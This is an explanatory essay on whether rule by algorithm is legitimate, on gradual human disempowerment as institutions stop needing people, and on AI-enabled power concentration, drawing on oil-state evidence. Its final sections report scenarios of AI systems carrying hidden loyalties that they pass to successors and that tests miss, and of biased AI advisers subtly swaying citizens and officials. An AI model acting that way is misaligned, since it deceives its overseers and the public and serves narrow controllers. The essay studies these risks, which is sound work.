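Danaher does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. He thinks that sabotaging such systems in defence of democracy, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged, would sacrifice too much. Understaffed tax authorities miss patterns in financial records that software can find, and the tax they fail to collect would have paid for public services. Resistance might also make government less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from prejudiced officials, and suggests that privileged people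 may prefer human discretion because they expect it to favour them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem. If Ana's agency went back to relying on its officials, it would get ten more claims in every hundred wrong, and a disabled person it wrongly refused would have a stronger complaint than Ana does.

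The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find some way for people to take part. Danaher considers four ways of doing this and doubts that any would be enough alone:

- **Human review.** A reviewer cannot check reasoning that nobody can follow. If the law permitted only systems that experts can interpret, citizens and judges would have to trust the experts, which brings back epistocracy.
- **Improving human minds.** Drugs or implants that raised everyone to the level of the cleverest people alive would reduce the advantage of experts, but the most complex systems would still be beyond everyone.
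- **Watching the authorities.** Advocates of "sousveillance" want ordinary people to record officials as officials record them. This gives people evidence, but no understanding of how an algorithm used it.
- **A personal AI.** An assistant could explain official systems to its user, but somebody else would have to build it, and governments and large companies would still control the best data. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top-ranked players could even be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often.

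Danaher's best hope is combining legally required review with some enhancement of human abilities, but he is pessimistic about getting the enhancement in time. Personal AI has arrived before the implants, and Ana can already ask a chatbot to explain the statute and draft an appeal. That would help her use any reasons the agency gave, but the chatbot cannot recover reasons the agency doesn't have. If it only assured her that the rejection was correct, she would be trusting the chatbot as well as the agency's system.

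### Habermas on technical answers to political questions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned more with what happens to public argument than with whether an individual can follow a decision. In the essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), he argued that governments in rich countries had come to justify themselves by delivering growth and preventing economic crises. Politics then looks like a series of technical problems. The public has nothing to contribute to solving them and is left to choose between rival teams of administrators. Habermas distinguished technical questions, about how to achieve a goal, from practical ones, about how people want to live together. He thought modern states increasingly treated practical questions as technical ones.

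Sætra's proposal seems to avoid this by letting people choose the values while machines find the policies. Habermas had already criticised a similar division of labour, which he traced to Max Weber, between politicians who set the goals and experts who supply the means. He preferred a model he took from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which experts, politicians and the public keep talking to each other, because people revise what they want once they learn what is possible and what they would have to give up. A society that fixed its values first and then handed over the rest would lose chances to change its mind.

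Whether Ana is able to work is partly a practical question, though it sounds purely medical. If she could manage three hours a day from home, in some pain, somebody would have to decide whether that counts as being able to work. If the system learned its answer from thousands of past decisions, then the agency has adopted a policy on how much pain a person should work through, and nobody has argued for it. The 95 per cent figure would then measure agreement with a judgement that the public might have rejected.

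This can happen without machine learning. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas described how welfare states, which relied on human officials and paper forms, gave people security but also forced their circumstances into categories that a bureaucracy could process.

Estlund objects to this tradition on theoretical grounds. Citizens who argue about disability benefits are arguing about what justice requires, as if there were an answer to find. Yet Habermas and many other deliberative democrats avoid appealing to any standard of justice outside the procedure of argument. Estlund finds it odd to treat public debate as supremely important while denying that the debaters could be right in the sense they intend.

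Habermas's later work doesn't require the public to debate every rule a large agency applies, which would be impossible. It allows officials to administer the law as long as the law comes out of a process open to public argument. By this standard, parliament could meet much of the objection to Ana's rejection by debating how much pain and how few hours count as being unable to work, and requiring the system to apply the result. This would be true even if individual decisions were not explained.

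### Reasons that people can check

Courts and agencies face a narrower demand, which political theorists call publicity. It draws on the work of the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that institutions must treat people as equals and that people must be able to see that they are treated this way. Everyone is fallible and biased about what justice requires, so assurances from those in charge are not enough. When an agency applies the law, publicity requires that its decision rest on reasons connecting the law to the facts of the case, and that the people affected have access to those reasons. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the agency is carrying out what the legislature decided.

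A correct result does not satisfy this demand. If police fine a driver because people with sports cars tend to speed, they wrong the driver even if the car was over the limit. The benefits system has a similar flaw because it compared Ana's records with those of earlier claimants and placed her among those who recovered.

As it stands, this part of the objection would also apply to doctors. A doctor predicting whether Ana will be well enough to work within a year would also rely on how similar patients have fared. But the doctor can say which features of her condition matter, for example that the damaged disc in her back has healed, and Ana can then produce a scan showing that it hasn't. The system might have relied on her postcode, and she would have no way to find out or to argue that her postcode is irrelevant.

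Publicity doesn't require reasons at every step, either. A police officer who recognises a face usually cannot explain how, so nobody loses an explanation if a camera does the same job. A moderate version of the requirement would allow opaque systems if the government publicly explains why it introduced them, and if people who appeal get a decision with reasons from a body that does not rely on such a system. The agency could then use its software for the first decision on Ana's claim but not the final one.

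Seth Lazar extends the demand beyond the people a decision directly affects. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he holds that people in general must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. He calls the resulting obligations democratic duties of explanation. A private letter to Ana would not fulfil such a duty, because citizens who will never claim the benefit also need to know if the system is rejecting more people in one region than another, or if an update has quietly made the test stricter. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* adds that giving an account is not enough, because citizens cannot be expected to abide by an algorithm whose standards they might reasonably reject.

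### The benevolent master

Republican philosophers, who have no connection with the American party, object to unchecked power even when nobody misuses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit considers the slave unfree because he can do as he pleases only while the master allows it, and he has to keep the master's goodwill. On this view, people are free when nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, a condition Pettit calls non-domination. A state constantly interferes with people, for example by taxing them, but it does not dominate them if they share control of it on equal terms and can contest what it does. As a test, Pettit suggests that people who lose out from a public decision should be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

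On this theory, the accuracy of the benefits system hardly matters. If Ana cannot appeal, and voters cannot practically change or replace the system, she depends on it to keep working well, as the slave depends on the master's mood. If she has a cheap and independent appeal, and parliament could return to the old arrangement next year, an opaque system may not dominate her at all. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025) takes up non-domination as an aim for the design of digital technology.

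It is less clear who dominates claimants. Domination is usually a relation between agents, and the benefits system may have no will of its own. If officials or a supplier can alter the system as they like, they dominate claimants. But if an agency has gradually come to depend on the system in a way that no one can undo, perhaps no one has power over it. In that case, republicans must either say that a process can dominate people or describe the loss in other terms.

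Thomas Simpson argues that non-domination is impossible because any government strong enough to restrain the powerful depends on the cooperation of many citizens, and if enough of them joined together, they could always turn on the rest. Republicans reply that an unorganised crowd is not yet an agent with power over anyone. Even if nobody can escape domination completely, Ana is better off with an independent tribunal than without one.

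### Does opacity matter in itself?

Danaher's argument depends on the claim that opacity directly makes rule illegitimate. Mikhail Volkov rejects this claim in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opaque rule is wrong because it violates rights and obligations. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. If so, the standards people use to judge human governments apply to algorithms with less force, and critics will need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

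The first half of this fits Ana's case well. If the law gives her a right to appeal, and she cannot prepare one without knowing why she lost, opacity deprives her of something she is owed. An opaque system for timing traffic lights may not deprive anyone of anything. Danaher could reply that the public has a right to understand how it is governed, but then his disagreement with Volkov would be about which rights people have, not about opacity.

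The second half is less convincing for governments as they are now. Software may have no obligations to Ana, but the agency does, and it cannot shed them by buying software. The District Court of The Hague took this approach to a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) recounts that the court held that the framework for the system violated the right to private life because it was not transparent and foreseeable enough. Volkov's point would matter more if an AI system governed with no human institution responsible for it.

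### What explainable AI would fix

Researchers in explainable AI try to give people usable explanations of a system's outputs. One method ranks the facts that most influenced an output. Another gives a counterfactual, for example that Ana's claim would have succeeded if her records had shown two more hospital admissions. Governments can also publish the code and the data.

A good explanation would do most for publicity, since Ana could check it against the statute and her own medical history. It would have to be faithful, naming the factors that actually produced the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls explanations one of the few ways to connect a system's technical performance with people's recognition of its authority, and warns that even accurate results look arbitrary without them. But a fluent letter that gave false reasons might win that recognition just as easily, leaving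 Ana feeling better about the decision but no more able to contest it.

Danaher would want people to be able to examine the explanation for themselves, which is harder. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower individuals but create new relationships of dependence among citizens, officials and AI experts. From the counterfactual about hospital admissions, Ana learns what would have changed the result, but not whether admissions are a sensible measure of disability. If the code were published, she would need an expert to interpret it. Pamuk instead proposes explanations meant to help the public scrutinise power.

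Explanation is useful but secondary for the other objections. It might reveal that the system counts someone who can do three hours of painful work a day as able to work. People could then debate that standard, but Habermas would still want the debate to happen. A republican would point out that a master who explains every order is still a master. Estlund asked what gives someone the right to decide, and a description of how they reached the decision does not answer that.

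### Do human officials pass the same tests?

Human decisions can be opaque too. An official who rejects Ana's claim may be tired or prejudiced, and may think of the stated reasons only afterwards, and nobody can inspect the official's brain to check. Most citizens could not follow the medical or legal expertise behind the decision. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts in this way, but calls it a compromise that society should overcome if it can, and fears that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* observes that privatisation, like the use of algorithms, arguably puts decisions beyond the reach of the public.

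The advantage of human officials is therefore that they can commit themselves to a reason that others can test, not that their thinking is transparent. If an official writes that Ana's back has healed, her doctor can contradict it, and a tribunal can ask why the same official approved a neighbour with the same scan. This works even if the written reason was not the official's real reason, because the rejection is valid only if the written reason holds up.

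Auditors can test software in a way that they can't test officials. They can run ten thousand invented claims through the system, changing only the claimant's sex or postcode, and see whether the answers change. Such an audit would provide part of the public explanation that Lazar asks for, although Ana would still not learn from it why her own claim failed.

Many existing agencies would fail these tests without using any AI. If a human official writes to tell Ana only that she does not meet the criteria, and an appeal takes two years, the publicity and republican objections apply in full. Critics of algorithms who accept such an agency object to the technology rather than to the lack of reasons.

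The agency could also let the system approve claims by itself but send every claim it marked for rejection to an official, who would have to find a reason in the statute and the claimant's file or else pay the benefit. Some people, perhaps including Ana, would receive money they were not entitled to, and taxpayers would bear the cost of giving reasons. The arrangement would fail if officials wrote whatever reason fitted the system's answer, because Ana would then have a letter she could dispute, but no one at the agency would have considered her claim.

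## The argument that people lose power once institutions no longer need them

An appeal tribunal would protect Ana only while the government kept paying for it and obeying its rulings. Critics of algorithmic rule explain what governments owe their citizens, while theorists of gradual disempowerment argue that governments provide it largely because they need their citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied these instead, rights like Ana's could gradually weaken without anyone setting out to abolish them.

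### Six claims about dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
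3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change regulations, for example, and the new regulations can make it richer.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

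The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues say that every institution so far has needed people, and that this has limited how badly institutions could treat them, since a state or economy that fails to meet basic needs eventually collapses. This limit is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The paper does not say that present institutions are just.

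### How people could drop out of the economy

Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer also earns money. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers receive about 60% of output, a share that had stayed about the same for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, which would leave workers few other tasks.

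This outcome can happen even if no firm wants it. Suppose one accountancy firm has a person check every set of accounts, while a rival lets AI sign them off. The rival is cheaper and faster, so clients leave the careful firm. Training an accountant takes years, but the rival can copy its software overnight. Employers also pay social security contributions for people but not for software. Once students expect AI to do the accounts, fewer of them train as accountants, so the careful firm runs short of staff and has another reason to automate.

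Income would then flow to whoever owns the AI instead of to workers. Workers gain little by striking if the firm can replace them overnight, and households with little to spend have less effect on what firms produce.

Wages may give no early warning. In a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. But in another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where machines remain unable to do some tasks, wages fall sharply and then recover. The economic half of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether people still do a sizeable amount of the work.

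### How votes could survive and matter less

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. A government that needs engineers pays for schools, and one that relies on income tax loses revenue when its citizens are ill. If a government relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would lose both reasons to look after people, though it might have others.

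Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Anyone who wanted to check the answers would need another AI system. Voters could still replace the ministers, but the new ones would consult the same systems. Protest would matter less to a state that could run without the protesters' cooperation, and there would be fewer soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

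Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state cannot be counted on to repair a failing economy, or a healthy public culture to repair a failing state, because influence between these systems can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape public policy and public attitudes. They also argue that relying on one institution to repair another can overload it. If governments support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them. If governments protect people from manipulative AI content, they gain control over what citizens hear. And if reformers give voters more direct power, whoever can manipulate the voters gains power too.

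This shows that checks between institutions can fail, but not that they usually will. Governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco against the wishes of a rich industry. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and the votes of people whose relatives had lung disease. The tobacco case doesn't show which of these mattered more.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

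Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, through investments or government payments, while their share of economic influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI companies might outbid households for land and energy, or firms might stop making goods that only humans use. The state would treat its citizens as a nuisance, under laws they could not read without a machine.

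People can govern themselves even if their share of the economy shrinks. Denmark produces well under 1% of the world's output, yet Danes govern themselves, because self-government requires control only over the decisions that bind them. People who owned a tenth of a vast AI economy might manage just as well if their votes still settled matters such as land use, policing and taxation. Kulveit and colleagues also object that humanity would lose the ability to direct most of its resources towards ends it has chosen. That would be a loss even for people who still governed their own towns and countries.

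Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment "permanent" only when people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They note that this could happen amid material prosperity. They also warn that evidence for one step in the argument does not automatically support the rest. The warning applies here because researchers have studied how a state's revenue affects its politics, but the predicted slide from lost influence to human extinction rests on argument alone.

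### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about incentives. They hold that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can affect whether the powerful stay in power. Once AI does the work, they argue, money spent on people will no longer earn a return, so powerful organisations will stop spending it. People may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that does not need educated workers will have less reason to pay for schools.

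The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to end up poor and badly governed. Many of them are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. Drago and Laine suggest watching government accounts for signs of a similar dependence. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies begin to reach such levels, they would take it as evidence that the curse has arrived.

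Kulveit and colleagues describe a whole civilisation drifting, including its culture, possibly with nobody in charge, while Drago and Laine describe organisations that humans will probably control for some time yet, and that neglect everyone else because it is profitable. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but Drago and Laine are more hopeful about a solution. They want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive instead of replacing them, so that institutions still need people, and they want to strengthen democracy in the meantime.

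### A worked illustration of leverage

In a hypothetical state, for example, citizens supply 80 of the government's 100 units of revenue. By striking, working less or evading tax, they can withhold a quarter of their contribution, or 20 units. They demand clean water, which would cost the government 15. The government would lose more by refusing than by paying, so it grants the demand.

Now suppose that AI companies supply 80 units and citizens only 20. Refusal costs the government a quarter of 20, which is 5. The water still costs 15, so the government refuses. In general, it gives way when

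w × T > C

where T is the revenue that citizens supply, w is the fraction they can withhold and C is the cost of what they want. With these figures, citizens get their water only if they supply more than 60 units.

The formula uses the amount that citizens supply, not their share of the total. If citizens still supplied 80 units while AI companies added another 920, the state would still lose 20 units when citizens refused, and a government that counted every unit would still give way. But a state with 1,000 units could survive that loss far more easily than a state with 100, which might have to leave police unpaid and close hospitals. A falling share therefore weakens citizens mainly by making their resistance easier to withstand. If their earnings also fall in absolute terms, they lose leverage even against a government that counts every unit.

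Enforceable voting rights change the calculation. Suppose citizens supply only 20 units of revenue but can vote the government out. Refusing them clean water raises the government's chance of losing office by 50 percentage points, and ministers value staying in office as much as 40 units of revenue. By refusing, ministers lose 5 units of revenue and an expected 20 from the added risk of defeat. That total of 25 exceeds the 15 they save, so they provide the water. But if ministers can tilt the election so that refusal adds only 20 points to their chance of defeat, the total falls to 5 + 8 = 13, and they refuse.

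The vote can thus replace economic leverage if somebody counts the votes honestly and makes the losers leave office. This now depends on human judges, officials and soldiers. Whether people would keep their power after automation then depends less on the share of revenue they supply than on whether those who enforce elections would still do so. The illustration also leaves out much of politics, including that citizens find it hard to act together to withhold anything, and that some governments provide clean water because they think it is right.

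### What oil states show

Oil offers a partial test, because it gives some governments a large income that depends little on their citizens' work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether the value of a state's fuel exports relative to its economy helped predict its score five years later. He controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier score.

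For each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports, a country's democracy score was about 0.035 points lower. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, this amounts to roughly 1.5 points. The effect was smaller in richer countries. According to the model, a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head would lose 0.93 points if it found an oilfield that produced $10 billion a year, while one with an income of $8,000 a head would lose 0.16. As the leverage argument predicts, exports of food and other farm goods, which employ many people and bring the state little direct income, did not make countries less democratic.

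But Ross also considered other ways oil might weaken democracy. Governments may spend oil money on patronage or their security forces, and growth based on oil may fail to produce the social changes, such as more specialised work, that tend to lead to democracy. He quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy. Harsh taxes had caused revolts, but the rebels did not ask for parliaments.

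A more serious difficulty is that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can account for lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross mentions in a footnote that his oil result was not statistically significant when he used this method.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their study on such comparisons, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 and had perhaps harmed the other eight.

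Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the two centuries offered little evidence about oil's effect, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on them. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil moved from dictatorship to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and at five times the rate of countries producing over $500 worth per person. The pattern held in models with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions about the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that lacked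 resources. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

The timing fits the leverage argument well. Oil did not protect dictators while foreign shareholders took the money, but it did once the money reached the government. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) tested this more directly in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*. Earlier researchers often had to use a country's resource income as a stand-in for what its government received, because data on government revenue were poor. They repeated the most convincing earlier methods with a new international dataset on revenue. Across a wide range of statistical techniques, they found a large effect, which they attribute to changes in government revenue rather than to resource income as such.

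Together, these studies make it likely that dictatorships last longer when they do not need to tax their people. They offer much less support for the claim that windfalls cause established democracies to decay. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

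Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 a head in resource income. Oman spent heavily on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of autocracies like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Omanis could still endanger their ruler even though they supplied little revenue.

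### Why an AI economy might differ from an oil state

Some differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Many oil states were already autocracies when the money came, whereas most of the countries that lead in AI or adopt it early, China aside, have long-standing elections and courts. Norway had already been a stable democracy since 1905 by the time it found oil. Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, who will keep buying regardless of what happens to the local population. AI companies sell largely to firms that sell to households, so they lose customers if households have no money. Drago and Laine answer that firms could come to trade mainly with one another and with the very rich, producing data centres, robots and rockets, but such an economy would be very different from today's.

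Other differences suggest the opposite. Oil replaces tax revenue but not people. Saudi Arabia still needs teachers, soldiers and clerks, and its government has a reason to educate its citizens because the oil will run out or lose its value. AI could replace both the taxes and the people, and it does not run out. If that happened, a government would stop depending on its people in several ways at once, which has never happened in an oil state.

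The government may also never receive the money. A determined government can seize the income from an oilfield because the oilfield can't be moved, but AI companies can book their profits in countries with low taxes. A government that failed to tax them would be short of money and would still depend on what its citizens earned. The threat would then come from the companies' influence over a weak state, not from a rich state's indifference to its citizens.

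The oil evidence gives good reason to think that how a state gets its money affects how long an autocracy lasts. It cannot show what would happen if a long-established democracy stopped needing its people's labour, because this has never happened.

### Would a democracy act in time?

Norway coped with its oil partly because it had capable officials who saw the danger early. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments relying on advanced AI would lose the ability to see such dangers early. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while ignoring slow structural dangers. Sahoo expects this habit to get worse when AI systems select the information that officials and the public see, because such systems favour whatever holds attention.

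Suppose a finance ministry has a small team that looks for risks to the banking system. A wave of layoffs dominates the news, so ministers move the team to emergency payments. The same thing happens the next year, and the best analysts resign. When the ministry later wants to question its AI system's forecasts, nobody there can do it, and rebuilding the team would take money from the response to the current crisis. The system keeps pursuing goals that officials wrote into it decades earlier, even if the public has changed its mind.

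In Sahoo's mathematical simulation of these feedbacks, people's capacity to govern fell below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as ways to contest decisions and minimum attention for important problems. These figures depend on the feedbacks Sahoo assumed and are not measurements of any government, so they are not a forecast. The model also assumes that institutions respond to incentives and never learn from the results. Real governments have sometimes protected long-term functions from short-term pressure, and Sahoo's remedies would extend this practice. They include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on certain major decisions even when AI would decide faster.

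### Is income without leverage secure?

Governments could respond to lost wages by taxing the gains from AI and sharing them out, perhaps as a basic income for everyone. This would relieve poverty, but people's income would then depend on the government's goodwill. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

Governments would also have to find a tax that works. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers commonly charge by the token. Under a 10% tax, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Because AI companies could misreport their tokens, the cloud companies that run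 the models would check the count from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues list how to tax people who run models on their own machines as one of the unsolved problems.

Economists often prefer to tax final consumption and exempt business purchases, so as not to discourage investment. Irwin and colleagues follow this rule, but it is hard to reconcile with their aim of stopping the tax system from favouring machines over workers. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would apparently pay no token tax on them, because they would be a business purchase.

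Even a well-designed token tax would restore the government's revenue but not the people's leverage. A state that lived on token taxes might resemble the rentier state that Irwin and colleagues want to avoid. Households would still have some leverage if they bought much of the taxed AI with money they had earned. If the government gave them the money, it could ignore a boycott because it could cut the payments in return. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, but a later government could repeal them. They also overstate the parallel with oil states by saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which Oman's record contradicts.

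Broad ownership of capital seems more secure, because owners receive dividends by right. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But ownership gives people less leverage than work does. A nurse who is angry with the government can stop working, but a citizen with a small stake in a national AI fund cannot stop the data centres from running or the companies from paying tax. In the illustration, ownership can raise T while leaving w close to zero. Large investors, however, can threaten to move their money abroad, which is one reason governments listen to them.

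Property also needs protection, and it can lose its value as a source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, newer companies, perhaps run by AI, could overtake the ones people own shares in today.

Alaska shows how such an income can fare in a democracy. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Voters then elected a governor who had promised to restore it, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. Residents could not control the size of the dividend, though abolishing it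 would have been politically risky for any politician.

Retired people do little paid work, and in many countries younger workers pay for much of their income, but governments are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. This suggests that people without economic leverage can keep an income as long as their votes count. However, workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and the owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support a basic income.

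Redistribution is therefore safest when combined with measures that keep power in people's hands. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopted such limits, they could also fall behind, leaving the largest economies in the states whose people had the least power. They conclude that the limits would need international agreement, which governments would have to reach while they still had reason to care what their citizens wanted.

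## The argument that automated institutions serve whoever controls them

Theorists of gradual disempowerment explain how a government might stop caring about its citizens without anyone wanting it to. Other writers worry more about people who would want this, such as a president determined to stay in office after losing an election, or the head of a company that supplies the state with AI. They argue that an automated ministry or army would serve whoever controlled it, because machines would carry out orders that human staff might refuse. Sociologists noticed a century ago that institutions run entirely by people also tend to serve those at the top.

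### Weber and Michels on who runs an organisation

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber argued that bureaucracies displaced older kinds of administration because trained officials who specialise, follow written rules and keep files do the work better. Their expertise also gives them power over their masters. A minister who stays for a few years is an amateur among experts, and the experts can protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber thought this held whether the master was a monarch, a parliament or the people.

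Yet Weber also observed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who captures its top posts. An occupying army has to replace only the most senior officials, and the rest carry on. In France, much the same administration had served emperors, kings and republics, and Weber concluded that coups had replaced revolutions there. In the lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), he treated this obedience as a matter of honour. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if the superior insists, the official should carry it out as if he agreed with it.

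Robert Michels, a younger colleague of Weber's, asked why even parties that campaigned for democracy ended up with a few people in charge. His main example in *Political Parties* (1911) was the German Social Democratic Party. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in meetings, so it hires officials. The officials learn to negotiate, run the party newspaper and manage the party's funds, until the members can hardly replace them. Most members are busy and grateful that someone else does the work. The leaders begin to care more about keeping their posts than about the party's aims, partly because many of them would have to return to manual labour if they lost those posts. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

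The American printers' union was an exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described the International Typographical Union, which had two lasting parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Union officers earned little more than printers, so they lost little when defeated. Printers worked odd hours and spent their free time together, in clubs where an opposition could form. This one union shows that Michels had found a tendency that conditions can strengthen or weaken. But the conditions that protected the printers' democracy came from their work. Once computers could set type, the union shrank, and in 1986 it merged into a larger one.

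### Why rulers have needed cooperation

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Soldiers and police moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building, so the Assembly could vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited the troops' reluctance for that quick vote. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him, sent the army in anyway, and imprisoned him.

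Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey that person, whatever the law said.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone involved in developing an AI system could make it serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If the system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
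- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves, which would be like having a huge expert staff when their opponents had none.

Even lawful projects have so far needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. It also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. Their rarity is less reassuring if the main reason is that plotters cannot recruit enough people.

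The argument is about future states, since governments still need human soldiers and police to hold a city. Armies also have reasons to be careful about handing weapons to machines, and a plotter who wasn't sure the AI would obey might not risk using it. 80,000 Hours answers that rivalry between great powers could rush armies into handing over weapons, and that tests might not reveal an AI's secret loyalty.

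### Concentration of power without a coup

Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, thinks power could become extremely concentrated while elections continue. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a future United States in which small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems. The companies that run these systems have biased them toward candidates who approve of the companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous payments wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. A small group decides foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both.

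80,000 Hours illustrates this argument with a fictional scenario in which a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models, which all use technology from one of the companies, predict collapse if the merger fails. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The president drops the proposal. Nobody has broken a law, and the bias is too subtle for weaker AI systems to detect.

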